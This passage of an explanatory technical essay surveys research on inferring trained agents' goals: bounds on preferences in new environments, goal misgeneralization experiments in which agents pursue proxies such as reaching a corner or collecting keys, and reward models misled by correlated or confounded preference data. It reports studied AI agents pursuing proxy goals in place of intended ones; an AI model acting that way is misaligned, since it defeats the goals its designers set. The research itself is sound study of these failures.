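| A | 50% | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
| B | 100% | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |

The preference gap is between $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$ and $1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The observer can't rule out either treatment, even though B worked twice as often as A for the patients at $z$. The bounds assign no probabilities to the models, so having more of the range above zero than below doesn't make B the more likely choice.

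The width of the range depends only on how often the new condition occurred in training. Each treatment's expected utility has a range of width $1 - P(z)$. To find the largest gap, we subtract the lowest value for A from the highest for B, and to find the smallest we do the reverse, so the two widths add up:

$$\text{width} = 2\,(1 - P(z)).$$

With $P(z) = 0.4$, the range of possible values for the gap has width 1.2. If the condition never occurred in training, the width is 2 and the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, a range the observer knew without any data.

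We can also calculate how common the condition must be before a prediction is possible. If B's success rate among the patients at $z$ exceeds A's by $\delta$, the lowest possible gap is $P(z)\,\delta - (1 - P(z))$, which is positive only if

$$P(z) > \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

In the example $\delta$ is 0.5, so the observer could predict the choice only if more than two-thirds of the training patients were at $z$. Even if B always worked for patients at $z$ and A never did, more than half of the training patients would have to be at $z$. Only 40% were, so no results could have let the observer predict the choice.

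### Hidden common causes

These requirements are much stronger than positivity, which means only that $P(z)$ is above zero. The difference comes from hidden common causes, such as a patient's general fitness, which might affect both blood pressure and recovery. Patients who naturally have blood pressure $z$ may then respond differently from those who reach it only because of the second drug, and the training data contain no patients of the latter kind.

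If the system's model has no hidden common causes of blood pressure and recovery, the two groups should respond alike. The system would expect A to work for 50% of the new patients and B for all of them, so it would choose B. With unlimited data, any positive $P(z)$, even one in a million, would then be enough to determine the gap. If $P(z)$ were zero, the gap could be anything from −1 to 1. Positivity is necessary with or without hidden common causes, but it determines the gap only in combination with something like exchangeability.

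A designer who controls a simulator can eliminate hidden common causes by setting a variable at random. The agent's model may still include them, though, because grounding only requires the model to predict correctly what happens in training. It is safer to include training environments in which someone deliberately sets the variable to $z$. An agent grounded in those environments must predict the results correctly, which reduces the width to zero. If the new environment fixes several variables and the training environments fix only some of them, each training environment gives its own bounds, and the observer can combine them like the three clinicians' ranges.

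Measuring more variables can also help. Suppose patients with the same heart rate and blood pressure fare equally well, whether their blood pressure is natural or due to the drug, and the system's model reflects this. Bellot and colleagues show that this kind of assumption narrows the range. The range may not shrink to a single value, because the second drug could also change patients' heart rates.

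In practice, both the system and the observer may know less about the new environment. If they know only that something about blood pressure will change, the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the training data. If they also know that 90% of the new patients will have blood pressure $z$, up from 40%, the gap for those patients is between −0.55 and 1. Bellot and colleagues also allowed for errors in the system's model. When its probabilities could differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance, the original range of −0.4 to 0.8 widened to about −0.55 to 0.88.

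### Doubt about the goal

All these bounds assume that the agent's goal is to maximize the recorded outcome, but the agent's model may be wrong about what produces that outcome. If a mouse maximizes its recorded reward and the cheese was always in the corner, the reward comes from the cheese in one grounded model and from the corner in another. For a maze with the cheese elsewhere, $P(z)$ is zero, so the gap between going to the cheese and going to the corner can be anything from −1 to 1. This framework therefore represents the ambiguity between cheese and corner as uncertainty about the mouse's beliefs.

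The observer may also doubt that the agent maximizes the recorded outcome. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the medical system has its own measure of health, and that when the recorded outcome is good, this measure is also good at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the time.

| What the observer knows about the system's measure | Possible preference gap |
| --- | --- |
| It is the recorded outcome | −0.4 to 0.8 |
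| $\alpha = 1$ | −0.6 to 0.8 |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| $\alpha = 0$ | −1 to 1 |

Even $\alpha = 1$ gives a wider range than the first row, because the system might also count some bad recorded outcomes as good. The extra width comes from disagreements between the two measures in training that the observer cannot see. If the measures agreed for every patient in training, the range would again be −0.4 to 0.8, because the bounds already allow for every possible outcome where data are missing.

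Some agents don't fit the framework. For example, a system trained never to take harmful actions may refuse the action with the highest utility. The bounds also leave out a language model's statements about what it would do, because these may not match its behaviour.

### Assuming that outcomes change smoothly

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a new policy would perform from a log of decisions made under another one. It normally requires the log to cover every action the new policy might take. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, replace this requirement with a limit on how fast outcomes can change. Let $\mu(x)$ be the average outcome of an action for people with characteristics $x$, and let $d(x, x')$ be the distance between two sets of characteristics. The function $\mu$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

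$$|\mu(x) - \mu(x')| \le L\, d(x,x') \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

An average outcome at one point then limits the averages at every other point, and the limit is tighter at nearby points. Suppose the cheese was never more than two steps from the corner in training, and the mouse's average return at two steps was 0.9. If the average return can change by at most 0.1 per step, it is at least $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ at five steps. If it can change by up to 0.3 per step, the average return at five steps may be anything from 0 to 1, as in Manski's bounds. Given data at several distances, we can use whichever gives the tightest limit. Khan and colleagues prove that this produces the narrowest range the assumption allows.

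The researchers tested the method on clicks from the Yahoo front page in 2009. Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random, so they could estimate the true click rate of any policy. They kept only the data that could have come from a more cautious policy that never showed certain articles to certain users. They then used this data to evaluate less cautious policies, for which 4.3% to 16.8% of cases lacked overlap. With $L = 1$, the method's ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than Manski's bounds.

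Choosing $L$ is difficult. The steepest change in the data gives a minimum, but outcomes could change faster where there are no data. Even the minimum can take a large sample to find. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, the fitted outcomes were consistent with $L = 2$ in every sample of 4,000 cases, but in only 11% of samples of 10,000. They recommend working backwards from the decision instead. For example, one of the Yahoo policies would certainly get a click rate of at least 4.5% if $L$ were 0.5 or less, so the next step is to judge whether that limit is plausible.

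*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to policies that adjust each person's existing exposure, such as cutting everyone's pesticide exposure by 20%. Other researchers often change such a policy to keep it within the data, but Koo and colleagues leave it unchanged. For each outcome outside a well-covered region, their bounds are the outcome at the nearest point in that region, plus or minus $L$ times the distance to that point.

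A study of 259 mothers in California shows how much correlations between features matter. Five of the seven pesticide classes measured were strongly correlated. A policy that reduced all seven together, by up to 20%, kept at least 97% of the adjusted exposures within the well-covered region. Reducing only neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, by 5% put a quarter of the adjusted exposures outside that region. The first policy is like moving the cheese and the dish together, and the second is like moving only the cheese.

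A standard analysis, which extrapolates without allowing for the gap, suggested that reducing neonicotinoids would lower the risk of hypertension at every reduction up to 20%. Koo and colleagues instead let the risk change by up to 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of distance, and their intervals included zero for reductions of 5% or more. In simulations with known answers, the standard method's 95% intervals contained the right answer as little as 60% of the time, and larger samples did not reliably help. Koo and colleagues' intervals contained it at least 95% of the time, but this fell to 93% when they set $L$ to a quarter of its true value.

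### Why smoothness is hard to assume for neural networks

Click rates and hypertension may well change gradually. To bound an agent's behaviour in the same way, we need a limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to guarantee such a limit for transformers, the kind of neural network used in most language models. They had to modify the design because a standard transformer has no finite $L$ over all possible inputs.

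With $L$ below 10, the paper's largest model correctly predicted the next piece of internet text 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. A version that matched the ordinary model's accuracy could only be guaranteed to have $L$ below $10^{264}$. A limit that large excludes nothing, so we are left with Manski's bounds.

The network may be less erratic than this guarantee allows, because the guarantee combines the worst case for every layer, and the network operated far from that worst case on real text. Researchers rely on upper limits like this one because computing the exact constant is too hard for large networks. Newhouse and colleagues got better results with a small image classifier, reducing the guaranteed $L$ from 7,618.8 to 15.2 with no loss of accuracy.

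Even with a reasonable limit on the network, distance would still be a problem. Khan and colleagues warn that most points in very high-dimensional spaces are far apart, which makes the bounds loose. They also warn that outcomes can differ sharply between categories, such as cheese in the corner and cheese elsewhere.

An agent's choices can change abruptly even if its network is smooth. When two actions have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the input can switch the agent from one to the other, and their consequences may be very different. The return can also change abruptly while the agent's behaviour stays the same. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets nearly the full reward if the cheese is on its route and nothing otherwise. Since the mouse succeeds in every training maze, an auditor who estimated $L$ from its returns there would get a value close to zero and wrongly predict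 that the mouse will succeed wherever the cheese is.

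## What trained agents do when the data leave the goal open

The bounds on the mouse's behaviour are wide because they allow for every goal that fits its training data. But training produces a single agent, which behaves in some particular way in a new maze. Researchers have observed thousands of agents whose training data left the goal open, and their behaviour in new situations is less arbitrary than one would expect from the bounds.

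### The first demonstrations

The coin experiment first appeared in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), which the researchers later revised and renamed. They used Procgen, a set of video games whose levels are generated at random so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route. In CoinRun, the coin game, the agent must also dodge enemies and obstacles on its way to the far right. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 levels, the agent still dodged the hazards and reached the end when the researchers moved the coin, but it collected the coin only by accident.

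The same pattern appeared in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. In a third game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

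"Reach the end of the level" only roughly describes what the CoinRun agent had learned. The agent has two parts: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward is still to come. In the revised version, Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and it made no discernible difference whether a coin was visible. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. An agent seeking what its critic valued would have stayed next to the wall, but this one walked through and kept going right all 114 times that it got there. The actor had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall that the critic valued, so the critic's estimates would have given the wrong answer about what the agent was pursuing.

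Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as $x + y - 3$ after asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. When the expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked the right number of questions. When it had none, Gopher tended to ask an unnecessary question, such as "What's 6?", before giving the answer. The samples lacked expressions with zero, one or three unknowns, but Gopher tended to fail only on those with zero.

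Researchers designed most of these tasks to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues point out that examples designed this way provide little information about how often it happens in practice.

### When a few distinguishing levels are not enough

Koch and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even 2% was enough to largely prevent the failure. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Their recordings, on a page called *coinrun videos*, show an agent that gets the coin even in the first four-fifths of the level, where the coin never appeared during training. The agent needed to see some variation in the coin's position during training, but not every position it would meet later.

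A little variation in the training data does not always help as much as these two results suggest. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy the next monster that attacks. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, which usually ended before the monsters were gone. In a test of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and it ended up with fewer apples than an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps. Yet its training data were enough to distinguish the goal of collecting apples from the goal of collecting shields, because it had earned rewards for apples and never for a shield. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not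 have this problem.

Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the earlier result about near violations, shows how an agent can fail to learn something that its data identify. If the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall $\varepsilon$ at which training may stop, then training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. For example, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 1%, a mouse that always runs to the corner is within 0.01 of a perfect score, and its designers would hardly notice the shortfall on a training graph.

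The theorem shows only that this can happen. To see whether it does, the researchers trained mice with ordinary reinforcement learning on mixtures containing from 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels. They then tested each mouse on 256 distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training held up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
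| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |

Below these shares, the mice did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they earned a high return as measured by the proxy goal, so they were still competent but at the wrong task. Training that repeats the levels where the agent does worst still worked at lower shares. Training for much longer helped slightly in the maze with the dish.

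Even at 1%, a million levels include 10,000 in which the cheese is not in the corner. Positivity holds and the reward is identified, yet the mouse learns the wrong goal. An auditor who finds that a combination occurs in the data therefore also has to ask how much return an agent would lose by ignoring it.

The change from one goal to the other is also gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some mice in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Mice trained with a larger share of distinguishing levels found the cheese in more of these positions. Neither "seeks the corner" nor "seeks the cheese" fits a mouse in the middle of this range.

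### Simple strategies come first

The theorem doesn't explain why training ends up at the corner so often. The likely reason is inductive bias. Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the true reward, easier to predict, or frequent when the true reward is rare. Moving right is simpler than locating a coin, and keys are more frequent than opened chests.

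Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, make the idea of simplicity precise. They start from an idealized learner, which spreads its belief over all possible settings of the network's parameters and shifts it towards those with low regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best possible return. After $n$ episodes, it favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

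$$F \approx n\,G + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $G$ is the policy's regret and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Roughly, $\lambda$ is small if a wide range of parameter settings would produce nearly the same performance, and large if the parameters have to be just right. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term. The learner therefore prefers simple policies at first, and switches to a complex one only when the extra regret has become too expensive.

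We can use this formula to estimate when the mouse would switch from the corner to the cheese. Let the cheese-seeking policy have no regret, and let the corner-seeking one lose an average of $g$ in each distinguishing level, so that its regret is $\alpha g$. The two values of $F$ are equal when

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{cheese}} - \lambda_{\text{corner}}}{\alpha\, g}.$$

Suppose the difference in complexity is 100 and $g$ is 0.5. The learner then switches after about 20,000 episodes if 10% of levels are distinguishing, after 250,000 if 1% are, and after 3 million if 0.1% are. If no levels are distinguishing, it never switches. Each tenfold drop in the share of distinguishing levels means the switch takes about twelve times as many episodes, so a training run of fixed length can easily end before the learner switches.

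Real training adjusts one set of parameters step by step, so it need not follow this formula. To find out whether it behaves similarly, Elliott and colleagues trained a mouse in a simplified version of the maze, with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere at all in the rest. The mouse went through three phases:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
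2. It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

At each change of phase, the regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts. The experiment is stronger evidence for the order of the phases than for any particular timing. It also helps explain the results with rare distinguishing levels, since a mouse that ends its training as a corner-seeker may have stopped at the second phase.

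### Looking inside the mouse

If corner-seeking is a stage on the way to cheese-seeking, traces of it might remain in a mouse's network even after the mouse behaves perfectly. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in mice trained with the cheese in the corner about 40% of the time. For each combination of starting positions for the mouse and the cheese, they estimated how the complexity of each part of the network would change if that combination became slightly more common in training. They call this quantity a susceptibility.

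At the start of the third phase, the mice went to the cheese from every direction, but the network processed one group of situations differently from the rest. In these, the mouse started below the cheese, to its right, or both, so a mouse heading for the corner could pick up the cheese on the way. The researchers suggest that the network kept a simpler routine for these cases from when it was trained to seek the corner, and built a more complex one for the others. The difference faded as training continued, although the behaviour hardly changed.

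The researchers also trained 101 mice with the cheese placed uniformly at random from the start. These mice had no reason to go through a corner-seeking phase, yet in 79% of them the network singled out one or two directions in the same way, and the directions varied from mouse to mouse. An observer who found this asymmetry in an unfamiliar mouse therefore could not tell whether it came from an old goal that behaviour no longer reveals or from chance. The method shows how a network divides up its task, but the researchers still had to rely on behaviour to know what each mouse was pursuing.

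The susceptibilities were more useful for identifying which training situations mattered. Two small groups of situations stood out during the first phase. In one, the mouse started on the left edge with the cheese immediately right of the corner, and in the other, it started on the top edge with the cheese immediately below the corner. A mouse that only moves up and left narrowly misses the cheese in both. When Elliott and colleagues removed these situations from training, 67 of 100 mice reached the cheese-seeking phase, compared with 89 of 100 when they removed other situations and 96 of 105 when they removed nothing. Agents therefore learn the goal much better from some distinguishing situations than from others, and a count of distinguishing levels would not show this difference.

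### Colour, shape and chance

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, one of the two goals is plainly simpler, but Koch and colleagues also wanted a case where neither was. In the revised version of their experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line that could be anywhere in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, so it seemed to have learned to follow colour rather than shape.

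Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to explain this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, and that this made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for yellow may therefore have been a preference for things the agent could see. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents in it. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on.

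Most of the first hundred agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference and were just as good at finding their way. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

The explanation lies in how computers store colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line equally well by looking for high values of red or of green, and nothing in training favours one over the other. On a black background, an agent that looks only at red can't see a green line, so it goes for the yellow gem, while an agent that looks only at green can see both objects. To test this idea, the researchers offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background. The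 agents split roughly evenly between the two, and their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. That leaves a good deal unexplained, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say the relationship was weaker than they expected.

An auditor could reasonably have listed colour and shape as the two tied features and missed the feature that many of these agents were using. The preference that looked like a general rule about colour was partly an accident of which channel each agent had come to rely on.

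Training also produced rarer behaviors by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on eleven choices between two objects. Several agents behaved in ways that none of the others did. For example, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining good at the task. A researcher who trained five or ten agents would probably miss such a case, and one who trained only that agent would draw the wrong conclusion about the rest.

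### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young tested how well an agent's training history alone predicts what it will pursue in a new environment. They trained 298 agents, each with a different history, to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had one goal throughout, such as a red cross, while others had a second stage of training with a different goal. In some cases the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

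The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. Rewards in training had done little to determine these choices, but the agents had something like a consistent ranking of the objects, which they had never had to compare. The researchers used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, calculated like a chess player's rating. Leaving out near ties, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

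Three patterns in these rankings stand out:

- Shape generally mattered more than colour. The agent trained on red crosses went for crosses of other colours, although the one trained on red diamonds followed the colour instead. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least.
- Earlier goals persisted. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still valued blue things and diamonds.
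- Old values got in the way of new ones. An agent that went from red diamonds to red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

The preference for shape is the opposite of what Koch and colleagues found. Brown and Young attribute it to a known bias of convolutional networks, the kind that most image-processing agents use. But Koch and colleagues also used convolutional networks, so that can't be the whole explanation. The two experiments also differ in the design of the network and in how the objects look on the screen. Neither shape nor colour can be relied on as the general preference of agents.

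To turn the patterns into predictions, Brown and Young built a small model of how values develop, which they call latent policy gradients. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others.
2. Give the object the value $v = \phi \cdot S w$. The ten numbers in $w$ change during training. The matrix $S$ stays fixed, and represents how quickly an agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others.
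3. Assume that an agent facing objects $a$ and $b$ reaches $a$ with probability $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1)$. The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate each stage of training by adjusting $w$ in small steps, so that the simulated agent becomes more likely to reach its goal. A bonus for randomness, with weight $\tau$, keeps this probability below 1. Start the second stage from the $w$ that the first one produced.
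5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to improve the match. These amount to 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

Without a distractor, each stage raises the value of the current goal until it equals $1/\tau$ and then stops. This is enough to produce the effects of training history. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent learns all features equally fast, that the features don't affect one another, that all values start at 0, and that training stops when the goal's value is 1. Each stage then divides the increase equally between the goal's colour and its shape.

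| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red diamond | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 1/2 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds only the remaining 1/2, split equally between red and the cross shape. The diamond shape keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. The red diamond is now worth 1.25 and the red cross 1, so the simplified model predicts that an agent offered both would prefer its old goal to the one it was just trained on.

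In the fitted model, features differ greatly in strength. On the scale that Brown and Young use, crosses have a strength of 8.9, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6. Red falls between crosses and diamonds, which fits the behaviour of the agents trained on red crosses and red diamonds.

The researchers compared the full model with versions that left something out. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted which of two objects the agent preferred, counting only episodes in which the agent reached one of them.

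| Version of the model | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Full model | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 78.6% |
| Training on one feature never affects another | 75.3% |
| Uses only the last stage | 71.7% |

The full model's accuracy is 87.7% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object are included. Predictions based only on the last stage of training are worse, so earlier training matters too. The order of the stages has little effect on average but a large effect for some pairs of goals.

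These percentages come from the same agents used to fit the model, but the model also worked on agents it had not been fitted to. On the researchers' main measure, random guessing has an error of 0.368 and the full model 0.151. When they held out a quarter of the training histories, the error on those was 0.153. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted agents with two, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378 for guessing.

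A model that treats colours and shapes separately has little room for improvement. When the researchers set each agent's values for colours and shapes directly from its own choices, instead of predicting them from its training, the error was still 0.125. To do better, a model would have to allow for combinations, such as valuing red crosses but not red things or crosses in general. Goals outside these mazes may depend much more on such combinations, and may not divide into a short list of features.

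The predictions also depend on having hundreds of similar agents to learn from. Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and at most two stages of training, and the strengths they found for crosses and diamonds may not apply to another network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with the same history can pursue different goals, and no prediction based on history alone can tell those agents apart. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so their results cannot show how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much comes from the random seed.

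## Reward models trained on preferences with tied features

The mice and the CoinRun agents trained on a correct reward that a program calculated. Nobody can write a program that calculates how good an essay is, so developers of language models often train a reward model on people's preferences and then use its scores as the reward. If features are tied in the preference data, the reward model can learn the wrong reward before the language model starts training on it.

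Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large one. A reward model that favours red regardless of size fits these choices perfectly, but it would wrongly score a small red box above a large blue one.

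### How preferences train a reward model

An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and picks one. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the annotator picks $y$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

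$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{w}) - r_\theta(x,y^{l})\big),$$

where $y^w$ is the response the annotator picked and $y^l$ is the other one.

Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt enters these formulas. As *Poolwise* (2026) points out, we can add any number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, and the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of responses to each prompt all stay the same. This usually does no harm. Developers typically train the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is then

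$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every response, and the factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to 1. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that adding $c(x)$ is potential shaping in a single-step episode. The size of the reward differences between responses does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses alike can therefore produce different policies.

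The unknown $c(x)$ is a problem when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to find the questions that a language model answers worst. Annotators could fix this by rating each response on a scale instead of choosing between two.

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), items can be meaningfully compared only if similar training comparisons link them. Even when four responses answer the same prompt, if annotators compare only A with B and C with D, their choices don't show whether A is better than C, unless the reward model can rely on features that the responses share.

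The differences in reward are also identified only if the Bradley-Terry model describes people correctly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows for annotators who pay limited attention and fall back on a default. If they pick the longer of two responses 73% of the time, the longer response might be better by 1, or it might be worse by 1 while a habit of picking longer responses adds 2 in its favour. Both explanations fit, and more choices of the same kind cannot show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity between a reward and a planner.

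### Overlap among hidden features

Long texts rarely repeat, so no data set comes close to covering every prompt with every pair of responses. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) discusses a related problem in estimating how one attribute of a text affects its readers. Overlap fails if researchers adjust for the whole text, because the text determines whether it has the attribute. The paper's solution is to learn a summary that keeps enough information to account for confounding but discards enough to restore overlap.

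With latent positivity, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take a similar approach to preferences. They divide the hidden features of a text into $Z^X$, which depends on the prompt alone, such as its topic, and $Z^T$, which describes the response in the light of the prompt, such as its correctness, tone or length. Let $L(x;y,y')$ be 1 if a person would pick $y$ over $y'$, and 0 otherwise. Their result needs four assumptions:

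1. Consistency: the choice on record is the one that the person would make when shown those texts.
2. Unconfoundedness, another name for exchangeability: the texts people see are unrelated to the choices they would make.
3. Latent sufficiency: texts affect the reward only through $Z^X$ and $Z^T$.
4. Latent positivity: every combination of the prompt's features and the two responses' features has a non-zero chance of occurring,

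$$0 < P(Z^X = z^X,\; Z^T = z^T,\; Z'^T = z'^T) < 1.$$

It then follows that

$$E[L(x;y,y')] = E[L \mid Z^X = z^X,\; Z^T = z^T,\; Z'^T = z'^T].$$

The left side is the probability that people would pick $y$ over $y'$, even if nobody has compared these two texts. The right side is how often annotators made the corresponding choice between texts with the same features. Sufficiency lets us replace the texts with their features. Positivity ensures that comparisons between texts with these features can occur in the data, and unconfoundedness ensures that the people who saw them are typical. Consistency ensures that their recorded choices are the ones we need.

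The condition includes the prompt's features because they can change which response is better. For instance, a summary should be more concise than a story. If the topic only added a constant to the reward, that constant would cancel like $c(x)$ and we could ignore the topic.

Real responses often violate or nearly violate latent positivity. For example, complete answers are rarely succinct, and answers about work rarely have an informal tone. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their assumptions are sufficient and not strictly necessary, because data from several environments may identify the reward under weaker conditions. Knowing that the reward is a weighted sum of the features can also help, as it did in the coin example.

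A harder problem is that the reward model has to learn the hidden features themselves from the same texts and choices, without being given a list of them. If two features always occur together, it may learn a single feature that combines them.

### When truthful responses also follow instructions

In their first experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a data set that scores responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They simulated annotators whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two qualities. When the correlation was high, the more truthful response in a pair was usually also the one that followed instructions better. The reward models were trained only on the texts and the choices.

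The researchers tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training data, and on pairs in which the two qualities favoured different responses. The second column below follows from a formula in the paper, which assumes normally distributed scores.

| Correlation in training | Training pairs in which the qualities conflict | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
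| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would get 50%. As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on similar pairs but by 6.7 points on conflicting ones, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would hardly notice a problem. The correlation explains only part of the gap between the last two columns. Even when the qualities were uncorrelated, accuracy was 4.8 points lower on conflicting pairs, probably because the qualities partly cancel and leave a smaller difference in reward. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap was 9.8 points.

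Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a near violation of positivity. Even at a correlation of 0.9, roughly 2,000 of the 15,000 training pairs should contain a conflict between the two qualities, so unlimited data would identify the reward. The difficulty comes from having limited data, like the variance inflation that correlated features cause in least squares. It is realistic, since the two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback.

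### When the annotator's objective determines the prompt

The second experiment concerns confounding. In many data sets, the people who choose between responses also wrote the prompts. Medical experts, for example, may ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like the jargon. Their expertise then affects both the texts they see and their choices, which violates unconfoundedness. Assigning prompts at random would remove the confounding, although experts and other people would still have different tastes.

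Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with HH-RLHF, a public data set in two parts. In one, annotators asked for assistance and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the data set marks the more harmless response as preferred. The original annotators did not judge the helpfulness of responses to harmful prompts, but other researchers had since added synthetic choices for the missing cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary $\rho$, the share of the 30,000 training pairs in which the objective (helpfulness or harmlessness) matched the type of prompt. At $\rho = 0.5$ the objective and prompt type are independent, and at $\rho = 1$ the objective determines the prompt type.

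They compared three reward models, each of which received the annotator's objective as an input:

- The base model processes the text and the objective together in one network.
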